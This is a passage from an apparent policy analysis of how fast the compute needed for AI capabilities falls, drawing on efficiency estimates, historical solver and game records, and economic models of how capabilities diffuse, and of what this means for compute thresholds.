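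That interval now looks too narrow. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reported a recalculated range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year around the same central estimate. Its author, Anson Ho, had worked on the 2024 paper. Ho also describes Parker Whitfill's objection that the equation treats every laboratory in a given year as having equally good algorithms. If the best algorithms tend to be used with unusually large or small amounts of compute, the estimate is wrong, and growth could be up to nine times slower. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

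Text prediction also differs from the abilities that concern governments. Benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge are closer to those abilities, but models soon score near the maximum on each one, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which they placed 179 models. To estimate how far extra compute alone moves a model up the scale, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute.

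The estimated slope was 0.168 points per unit of ln(compute). Among the most capable models, scores rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. The slope comes from twelve Llama models, and the result depends heavily on which of them are used. Using only the second generation gives a fourfold fall each year, while using only the third gives a twentyfold fall. Including the uncertainty within each generation widens the range to between no improvement and a fiftyfold improvement a year. Following the models with the most efficient algorithms, instead of the most capable models, raised the central estimate to ninefold a year.

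In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much higher figure in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a 57-fold fall, rounded to 60 in the title.

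The lines give very different rates. In the results table of the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one score shows a twofold annual fall and another a fall of nearly 30,000-fold, based on six record-holders in under seven months. Removing the second score lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is more trustworthy because such outliers barely affect it.

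Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark-combining paper, argued in the comments that two models accounted for the result, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reputedly used enormous compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median. Shah withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable. He agreed, though, that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring, and his own forecast for one score implied roughly a 13-fold fall in the year to September 2026. Scher expects 20-fold a year overall, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

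Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 figure, it includes post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from the same month, lists lower estimates. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, and other researchers estimated about threefold from falling prices.

### Why the published rates differ

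| What the estimate covers | Published | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained image classifiers | 2020 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Published image classifiers | 2022 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Text prediction, before post-training | 2024 | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 2025 | 6-fold | 5 months |
| Combined benchmarks, most efficient algorithms | 2025 | 9-fold | 4 months |
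| All training, one researcher's judgement | 2026 | 10-fold | 4 months |
| Catching up with existing scores, median | 2025 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| Catching up with existing scores, weighted average | 2025 | 57-fold | 2 months |

The newer estimates in this table cover more recent years, but they also measure different things, so the table doesn't show that progress has sped up.

Some of the difference between estimates comes from how they measure capability. Benchmark scores reflect everything a developer does to improve a model, including training it to reason at length before it answers, which text-prediction error mostly doesn't capture. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Part of that gain shifts compute from training to use, because a reasoning model uses more compute every time it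 answers a question. Developers also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first achieves it. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements help the leading developers reach capabilities that nobody has yet. Frontier progress is harder to measure because doing so requires knowing how an old algorithm would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a threshold that marks a known capability, and it is probably the faster of the two.

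One reason it is faster is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model, with 3% of the training compute. Ho and his co-authors excluded distilled models from their benchmark study, while Scher's catch-up estimates include the effect. Either choice can be right. A law that counts only the final training run would leave out the large model's compute, so distillation weakens its threshold. But somebody has to train the large model first, and distillation does not help anyone build a more capable model than that one with the same compute.

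Better data is the other large contributor, and OpenAI excluded it by using a fixed set of pictures. Language-model developers now filter their text heavily and generate some of it with other models. Ho found it hard to believe that algorithms alone could explain his estimate of a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate their efficiency would differ about a millionfold, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the gain comes from data and prefers the term "software progress". A limit written in FLOP goes out of date just as quickly whether the saving comes from the data or the algorithm.

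Barnett's 2026 paper gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, with the lower end taken from the text-prediction study and the upper end from Scher's weighted average. The range is wide partly because the two sources measure different quantities and partly because each estimate is uncertain. It seems a reasonable central guess that the compute needed to match an existing general-purpose model falls about tenfold a year, though the evidence doesn't rule out threefold or thirtyfold.

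### Gains that appear only at scale

All these rates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a large one. Erdil and Besiroglu questioned this in 2022, citing an experiment by Andrej Karpathy. A miniature version of a modern image Transformer performed poorly when he trained it with only as much compute as a network from 1989 had used.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by removing techniques from a small Transformer. Most techniques had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from replacing an older type of network called an LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Combining the claims made for individual techniques would therefore overstate progress.

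They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers. Dividing compute better between network size and training text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might have brought only a 20-fold gain over the same period, less than the improvement in hardware.

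These numbers rest on a long extrapolation, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budgets the conclusions describe. The researchers also had little guidance on how to scale up LSTMs well, and better settings could narrow the gap. They did not test improvements in data or post-training. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) treats the matter as settled and says the standard way of estimating algorithmic progress is misspecified. Experiments of this size cannot support that much confidence, though the effect they found was large.

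If the effect is real, past rates are a poor guide to future ones. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same efficient modern design. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, but only because the models are getting bigger. It stays at a constant factor of two when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer. A regulator who projected the first trend forward would expect the compute needed for today's capabilities to keep falling, even though the example involves no new algorithms.

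Scale dependence would also delay the point at which small clusters could carry out dangerous training. An improvement that cuts the compute needed for a large run by a factor of 300 may cut it by only a factor of ten for a small one. As the compute needed for a capability falls, further improvements of this type would save proportionally less. Gains from better data or distillation might not depend on scale in the same way.

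### The compute behind new algorithms

Developing an algorithm takes compute too, because researchers have to run experiments. If they need a lot of it, restricting compute would also slow the progress that makes thresholds obsolete. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates how much compute was used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation.

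Many of the 36 innovations needed surprisingly little compute. The experiments for the original Transformer ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 250,000 times less than the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, although some of these required many chips at once. If regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

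His figures cover only published experiments, so they miss failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers under a strict limit would probably learn to use less compute. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, that amount was growing 2.5-fold a year, so limits may restrict more research in future than they would have in the past. The study also counts each innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to just two.

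Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, a less reassuring result for researchers short of compute. The Transformer shows how both findings can be partly right, since inventing it took little compute but most of its benefit appeared only when developers trained much larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from this pattern that attempts to limit algorithmic progress without also limiting compute will probably be ineffective.

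A ban on training runs above a certain size could therefore slow some of the progress that would otherwise undermine it, though researchers could still make many discoveries below the limit. A threshold that only requires developers to report their training runs does not slow this progress, because they can still scale up.

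## Older records from solvers, games and cost contests

Programmers were finding faster methods long before anyone retrained AlexNet. Chess programs, planning software and physics simulations have performance records going back decades, and some distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to faster machines. Most measure the computing needed to solve a problem rather than to train a model, so they can't provide a doubling time for a compute threshold. But they do show whether compute requirements fell only for neural networks, and whether anyone could have expected the decline before 2020.

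### Chess, Go and other fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected such records for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace wanted to know how quickly an AI might improve once progress depended on rewriting its own algorithms, and used the history of ordinary algorithms as a guide. The survey covered logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. In many of these areas, gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware.

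The cleanest way to separate software gains from hardware gains is to run old and new programs on the same machine. An international contest came close to this for Boolean satisfiability solvers, which look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. The contest used the same processors in 2007 and 2009 and similar ones in 2011. On 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests, the best solving time fell by about 19% a year. Grace's summary, which also covers randomly generated problems, puts the yearly gain at 5–15%.

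For chess, Grace estimated the contribution of software by subtracting the contribution of hardware from the total improvement. The best programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The share due to hardware depends on how many points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast. Posters on chess forums put this at 60, but one ratings list's switch to new machines in 2008 implied 30 or fewer. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 yearly points by the first figure and at most 15 by the second. Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half fits this evidence, but so would quite different estimates. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year, and Grace again attributed roughly half of that to hardware.

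The other fields are harder to interpret. The physics data come from a 2004 report that made the case for large-scale simulation, and Grace suspected its authors of choosing examples that showed progress. In factoring, the record grew by 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set records also rose about ten-thousand-fold, so the contribution of algorithms is unclear. The range of 50–100% therefore rests mainly on two games and a chart from a report that argued for funding.

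Taken at face value, it implies that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to four years if hardware doubles every two. At that rate, a threshold with a tenfold safety margin would last seven to 13 years. OpenAI later found a faster doubling time of 16 months for ImageNet.

Machine learning looked like the least promising field. Grace could find only records of accuracy, and these showed steeply diminishing gains. But the report also quotes an email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, credited AlexNet's victory a few months earlier to a "ridiculously efficient implementation" on graphics chips. Hernandez and Brown later measured the efficiency gains missing from these records.

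### Half a million times faster

The fastest gains in Grace's survey came from mixed-integer programming, a method for finding the best plan when some choices come in whole units. One of the method's first successful uses was choosing which mines Britain's National Coal Board should close. Companies have sold software for such problems for decades, so researchers can compare successive releases on the same machine.

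*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a late-2007 test of twelve releases of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 1,892 real problems from industry and universities. Bixby used identical computers and limited each run to 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive releases, he averaged the ratios of their solving times on the problems that at least one of them had solved. Multiplying these averages gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000-fold.

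Hernandez and Brown report a larger figure, 500,000-fold in about 20 years, which means a doubling every 13 months. Moore's law delivered about 1,500-fold over the same period. The additional gain comes from Gurobi, a newer solver. Its first release, in 2009, performed about as well as the latest CPLEX, and by 2012 it had become 16.2 times faster:

29,000 × 16.2 ≈ 470,000

The total therefore combines a series of comparisons on different sets of problems, with two products in the middle of the series treated as roughly equivalent, and Bixby did not time the first solver against the last.

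The time limit probably makes the estimate too low. If an old release would have needed a week to solve a problem, the test recorded only 30,000 seconds, which understates the newer release's advantage by a factor of 20. Early solvers presumably hit the limit more often, so their solving times were understated the most.

The gain may instead be overstated. Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi, had helped develop CPLEX and chose the test problems himself. Hernandez and Brown point out that he had an incentive to show large gains, and they knew of no related field with faster measured progress over those years. But public benchmarks run by Hans Mittelmann, an outside academic, supported the comparison between the two solvers, and Bixby reports that rival programs performed just as impressively on them. Even if the true gain were ten times smaller, the doubling time would rise only from 13 months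 to 16.

Hernandez and Brown found the trend surprisingly consistent, which they attribute partly to averaging over many problems. Progress varied more from one release to the next, and the largest jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998. Commercial solvers had used almost none of the relevant theory published over some thirty years until CPLEX's developers set out to include as much of it as they could. A regulator could have followed that theory in the journals and still had little chance of predicting when a company would use it.

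In linear programming, the simpler version in which choices need not be whole numbers, extrapolating the recent trend would have given badly wrong forecasts in both 1985 and 2004. In the mid-1980s, specialists thought its main algorithm had little room left to improve. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made one leading solver about 3,300 times faster, a doubling every 16 months, while machines became 1,600 times faster. Progress on the standard algorithms then essentially stopped and had not resumed when Bixby wrote in 2012.

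### From $2,323 to $12.60

Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a contest that began in 2017, recorded the dollar cost of training neural networks. One task was to train an image classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the level ResNet-50 achieves. The cost of this task fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown cite this alongside their own estimate that the operations needed to reach nearly the same accuracy fell tenfold.

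They date the $12.60 result to September 2017, which must be a mistake, because the $2,323 entry dates from October of that year. Stanford DAWN's full results put the $12.60 run in September 2018, and its first-round ranking supports the later date by listing $49.30 as the lowest cost in April 2018. The cost therefore fell 184-fold in eleven months. If all of that came from better algorithms, efficiency would have doubled about every six weeks.

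| Date | Network | Rented hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | Four M60 chips (Amazon) | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323.39 |
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | Eight K80 chips (Amazon) | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| January 2018 | ResNet-50 | Eight V100 chips (Amazon) | 14 hours 38 minutes | $358.22 |
| March 2018 | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU (Google) | 12 hours 27 minutes | $82.07 |
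| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | Eight V100 chips (Amazon) | 2 hours 57 minutes | $72.40 |
| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | Cloud TPU (Google) | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |

Hernandez and Brown explain that a dollar figure combines the effects of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the chips' capacity. Of these, only better algorithms necessarily reduce the number of operations. The two entries from October 2017 used the same network on different chips and software, and one cost less than half as much as the other. Starting from the cheaper one cuts the factor of 184 to 88. Later entrants saved operations by switching to ResNet-50, a smaller network from the same family, but it had already existed for two years.

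From January to April 2018, the cost of training ResNet-50 on the same type of Amazon machine, at the same hourly price, fell fivefold. The April entry came from a team at fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, whose post *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) lists "algorithmic creativity" first among its findings. Even with the same type of machine, the contest results don't show how much of the gain came from doing fewer operations and how much from using the chips more fully. The price in the title differs from the official $72.40 because the organisers did not use the team's actual cost.

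Lower rental prices account for part of the drop in cost between Google's two entries. From March to September, the cost fell 6.5-fold on the same network and the same kind of chip. Training became 4.5 times faster, and the implied rental price fell from about $6.60 an hour to $4.60.

In Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018), the organisers analysed the leading entry on a smaller image test and found that it needed software, hardware and statistical improvements together. The fall in cost also slowed sharply, and the lowest cost had fallen only to $7.43 when the contest closed in March 2020. Much of the early fall probably came from correcting an expensive starting point.

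### Textbook algorithms improve unevenly

All these examples come from fields that somebody had a reason to measure. Sherry and Thompson (2021) were more systematic in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They compiled 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

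They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the rate at which work grows with the size of the problem. If one method takes about n² steps for n items and a later one takes about n, the gain is n²/n = n, or a million-fold for a million items. With t years between the two, the average yearly improvement is

(old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1

Just under half the families showed little or no improvement. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced a hopelessly slow method with a practical one. The typical family lay far below that:

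| Items in the problem | Median yearly improvement | Implied doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

The gains grow with the size of the problem, much as the Transformer's did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

Sherry and Thompson also found that progress within a family comes in rare, large steps. One of their examples is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers reduced this to n², then n log n and, in 1982, n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain. No further gain of this kind is possible, since a program has to read every number at least once.

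However, their measure misses much practical progress. It covers only exact methods with guaranteed answers, which excludes neural networks. It also leaves out any gain that doesn't change the growth rate, and counts a move from one exponentially slow method to another as no improvement. Known general methods for integer programming still take exponentially long in the worst case, so Bixby's half-million-fold speed-up would probably score zero. Nearly half of families stagnated by this measure, but the software people use for those problems may still have become faster.

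### What the successful fields hide

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that algorithmic gains had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson traced the supporting evidence to linear solvers alone. It came from Bixby (2002), which relied mostly on CPLEX. Grace's figures for integer programming also come largely from Bixby, as does the 13-month doubling time in OpenAI's paper. Much of the evidence for these three claims therefore comes from one author and two related products, so they are not independent evidence of the same pattern in several fields.

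Grace acknowledged this problem and advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic. Fast progress attracts attention, and people who compile records often want to show that their field deserves funding. Contests give better evidence because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results.

Results for satisfiability solvers suggest how much the choice of problems can affect measured gains. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, chose a set of problems to illustrate its fast progress. One of them took a 1994 solver 311 seconds and a 1996 solver 0.02 seconds, a gain of more than 15,000-fold, though the hardware is uncertain. The contests showed yearly gains of 5–15%, but they covered a later period, so the choice of problems may not explain the whole gap. However, Marques-Silva's set also includes a problem that no solver finished within the time limit, even in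 2008.

This bias matters less for AI. Large language models attract far more money and talent than a typical textbook algorithm, so fields with sustained commercial effort are probably a better comparison than Sherry and Thompson's median family. Those fields had already seen large algorithmic gains over decades, so someone drafting a compute threshold in 2013 could have known that the computing needed for a fixed result tends to fall, and that a limit meant to last ten years would need a way to change. But the drafter could not have worked out from the records how often to change it. Integer programming and linear programming had the same customers and many of the same developers, yet integer programming kept improving after 2004 while linear programming stalled.

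## Models of who gains when training gets cheaper

A better algorithm lets a small company train a model that only a large one could afford before, but the large company can use the same algorithm to train something more capable. Several researchers have built simple models of this situation. Their work gives supporters of compute thresholds a partial reply to the efficiency objection, because old capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead.

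### Data efficiency in early 2020

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) developed the earliest of these models, which concerned data rather than compute. They presented their paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, at a conference in February 2020, three months before OpenAI published its ImageNet measurement. They wanted to test the common intuition that firms with little data would catch up with data-rich firms if AI systems could learn from fewer examples.

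Their production function is p = f(d), where d is the amount of training data and p is the system's performance. They assume that more data always helps, but that each extra example eventually helps less than the one before. Better data efficiency replaces f(d) with f(g(d)), where g(d) is greater than d, so the system performs as if it had more data. In one special case, f(d + c), everyone gains the same fixed amount of data, c, for instance from simulation. In another, f(a × d), every example becomes more valuable by the same factor, a, perhaps because engineers have placed their sensors better.

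Who gains depends heavily on which of these two forms applies. If performance rises with the logarithm of data, a bonus of 1,000 examples greatly improves the performance of a firm that has 100 and barely changes that of a firm that has a million, whereas doubling the value of every example raises both firms' performance by the same amount. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually take the multiplying form, which is more favourable to leaders.

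Tucker and colleagues identify two effects under either form. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less data, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of data produces higher performance, including for the firm that already had the most data.

Tucker and colleagues accepted that greater efficiency might narrow the gap between firms, but they gave several reasons why large firms could gain more. A program that increases customers' engagement by 5% is worth more to a company with many customers. Where the best product takes nearly the whole market, an improvement that everyone shares leaves the ranking unchanged. A self-driving car has little value until it is good enough to sell, so a gain that lifts only one or two firms past that point concentrates the market. Small improvements can also be valuable near a performance ceiling. Raising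 a system's success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the average number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999.

They were equally cautious about misuse. Deepfakes are disruptive because they need so little data. A 2019 system could work from as few as 32 video frames. The access effect makes malicious people more likely to obtain such a capability, but it also helps defenders. A program that finds security flaws can help an attacker break into a network or help its owner repair it. The net effect depends on whether attack or defence is easier in that field, how quickly people adopt defences, and which side's abilities improve faster as efficiency rises.

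Tucker and colleagues left the cost of computing out of their model and suggested that other researchers study what happens when computing power changes.

### From data to compute

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, did so in November 2023, and they credit the earlier paper with many of the ideas. They start from money. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, and training turns those operations into performance p = f_a(b). Together,

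p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. The access effect now means that a given performance costs less to reach, and the performance effect means that a given budget buys higher performance. Both effects include the gains from cheaper hardware.

The paper describes three kinds of actor: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. A "Capability X" appears once a model's performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at first. As efficiency improves, everyone's performance rises, and the large investors pass that level first because they started closest to it. Companies with moderate budgets follow, then individuals and academics. By then the large investors have moved on to capabilities that nobody else has. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to reach these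 groups in the same order, with possible exceptions for specialised models that need little compute.

Much of this reasoning was available well before 2023. Tucker and colleagues described both effects and made the arguments about competition and misuse. A few months later, Hernandez and Brown multiplied growing compute budgets by efficiency gains to get effective compute. Anyone who combined the two papers in mid-2020 could have replied to the efficiency objection. Pilz and colleagues later made the connection explicit and drew lessons for governments, including close oversight of the largest compute investors.

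### A leader with 100 times the budget

Pilz and colleagues describe their curves as purely conceptual. To put numbers on them, suppose that

performance = log10(budget × efficiency)

The follower has a budget of 1, the leader has a budget of 100, and both use the same algorithms.

| Efficiency gain | Follower's performance | Leader's performance | Time at a 16-month doubling | Time at threefold a year |
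|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| 10-fold | 1 | 3 | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 100-fold | 2 | 4 | 8.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 10,000-fold | 4 | 6 | 17.7 years | 8.4 years |

The two-point gap never closes, but the follower reaches the leader's original level once efficiency has improved 100-fold. That takes 8.9 years at OpenAI's 2020 rate, 4.2 years at threefold a year, and two years at tenfold a year. The tenfold rate is closer to recent estimates for general-purpose models.

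The follower reaches level 2 on the same date however much the leader spends in the meantime, though the gap between them grows to about 4.5 points after 4.2 years if the leader quadruples its compute every year. Cheaper chips would bring that date forward. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the wait falls from 4.2 years to 3.2 if hardware price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and the follower's annual spending stays the same. The follower's training run would then use about 1/35 as many operations as the leader's original run.

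The example also shows how much warning a government might get. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and chip prices stay constant, a company with $1 million could match such a model 4.2 years later, and a person with $10,000 could do so 4.2 years after that.

### Relative and absolute capability

The performance effect can preserve a leader's relative advantage by keeping its models ahead of everyone else's. But it does not stop the follower's absolute capability, meaning what the follower's models can do, from rising.

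The reply therefore works well for rules aimed at the leading companies. If new dangers appear first in their models, a government can learn about them by requiring those few companies to test their models and report the results. Heim and Pilz write that oversight of large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to prepare during what they call the critical period, the interval before many other groups can reproduce a capability.

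The leader's continued lead does not help a rule aimed at a fixed dangerous capability. Suppose that a model at level 2 can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The follower can train such a model after a 100-fold efficiency gain, and the weapon is just as deadly even if the leader has reached level 4. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make the same point about tasks such as automating a phishing campaign or reproducing a software vulnerability. Most of the harm may come once a model can do the task at all, and developers with fixed budgets may eventually be able to train such a model.

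The performance effect weakens a ban on training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, because companies that obey it can still train better models every year at the permitted size. After a 100-fold gain, a company at the limit would have a model as capable as one that would originally have needed 100 times the permitted compute. The access effect weakens a voluntary pause by the leaders. Pilz and colleagues think such a pause would probably work only while few actors had access to the capability, and the access effect steadily adds more. In the example, a leader that stopped at level 2 would lose its entire lead in 8.9 or 4.2 years.

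### Whether everyone gets the better algorithms

In the example, both actors have the same algorithms, but companies increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leading companies also design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues expect such private advances to widen the leaders' advantage, which would also lengthen the critical period.

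Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Differences between developers were larger, with some up to 61 times more efficient than others. A 61-fold advantage would offset most of a hundredfold difference in budget.

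However, the private advantage mattered more for making small models efficient than for advancing the frontier. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and the authors mention a fall of nearly 8,000-fold when they include smaller ones. This roughly fits the access and performance effects, in which compute keeps the leaders ahead while older capabilities come to need much less of it.

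For their frontier result, Mertens and colleagues use Llama 2 70B as the best model of their first period, although GPT-4 was already available and had used far more compute. Their estimate that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold is therefore probably much too high, and they may overstate how much of the progress came from scale. Their "secret sauce" also includes good datasets and the use of larger models as teachers, so it does not measure secret algorithms alone.

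Even a published algorithm may help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments on LSTMs and Transformers that progress has favoured those with more compute, because the largest savings appear only at scale. If the follower's efficiency improved only threefold each time the leader's improved ninefold, the gap in the example would widen, and the follower would wait twice as long as forecast from the leader's gains.

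Other kinds of progress, such as distillation, favour followers. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, warns that algorithms may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, a difference that effective compute does not capture.

A follower may not need to train a model at all. Large developers sometimes publish a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, or spies might steal them. Anyone with the parameters can run the model without repeating the training. Fogelson and colleagues report that cheaper models with public parameters have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. Some of the cheaper models come from developers with large budgets, so this does not refute the longer waits in the example. But for many users, the critical period ends when the first comparable model is published.

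### Whether more compute keeps paying

The gap in the example stays constant because of the logarithm. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders lose their advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved accuracy little since then.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns could have this effect on language models generally. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The reducible part of a model's text-prediction error shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.155, so after t years the gap between the two is proportional to

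0.81^t − 0.66^t

The first term is the follower's error and the second is the leader's. The gap between them peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has little error left to remove. After ten years the gap is still more than 40% of its peak, and after twenty it is about 6%. Under an older scaling law, the peak comes at about ten years.

They found mixed evidence in real models. The gap between the best models and those in a fixed price range had narrowed, but it seemed constant or growing when they compared models by size. They also doubt that the argument holds for models that learn from data they generate themselves, or where developers compete directly and a small difference in error can decide who wins.

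Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, later showed that the conclusion depends heavily on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no limit and grows steadily enough, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The measure in the example grows with the logarithm of compute, which is too fast for the gap to close.

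Cheaper training can narrow the gap between two models' error rates without changing the ratio between them. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose that the follower's model fails at 20% of its tasks and the leader's, with 100 times the compute, fails at 10%. A 100-fold efficiency gain would cut these rates to about 10% and 5%, and another would cut them to about 5% and 2.5%. The gap would shrink from ten percentage points to two and a half, but the leader's model would still make half as many errors. A hospital that needs 95% accuracy could then buy either model, while a company that runs long chains of tasks without supervision would still pay more for the leader's.

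A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, however much stronger the best chess computers become. Someone who only needs to beat a human has no use for the extra strength, and the same may be true of someone who only needs a model good enough to plan an attack. Whether the leaders' advantage lasts therefore makes little difference to a rule about a fixed capability. It matters much more for defence, where the defender's model may have to outperform the attacker's.

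### Whether defences arrive in time

Pilz and colleagues hope that leading AI companies can use their stronger models to protect everyone else. In computer security, for example, a leading company could use its model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. If performance reached a ceiling, a company with more computing power could still run many more copies of its model.

Using the most advanced models for defence would not work everywhere. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker model. Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence may depend on different skills, so a lead in one skill does not guarantee protection against attacks that use another. Relying on the most advanced models would also be dangerous if they are hard to control. For biological threats, Pilz and colleagues suggest controls outside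 AI, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

Defences also take time to build and install. Companies may have no commercial reason to develop them, so governments might have to pay, and security software may need legal permission to act on sensitive networks. The critical period is shorter in practice if the leader doesn't test its model thoroughly and takes months to notice what it can do. In the example, a defence that takes five years to prepare would be ready before the follower's model if efficiency doubled every 16 months, but almost a year late if it tripled every year.

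## What governance writers said before 2023

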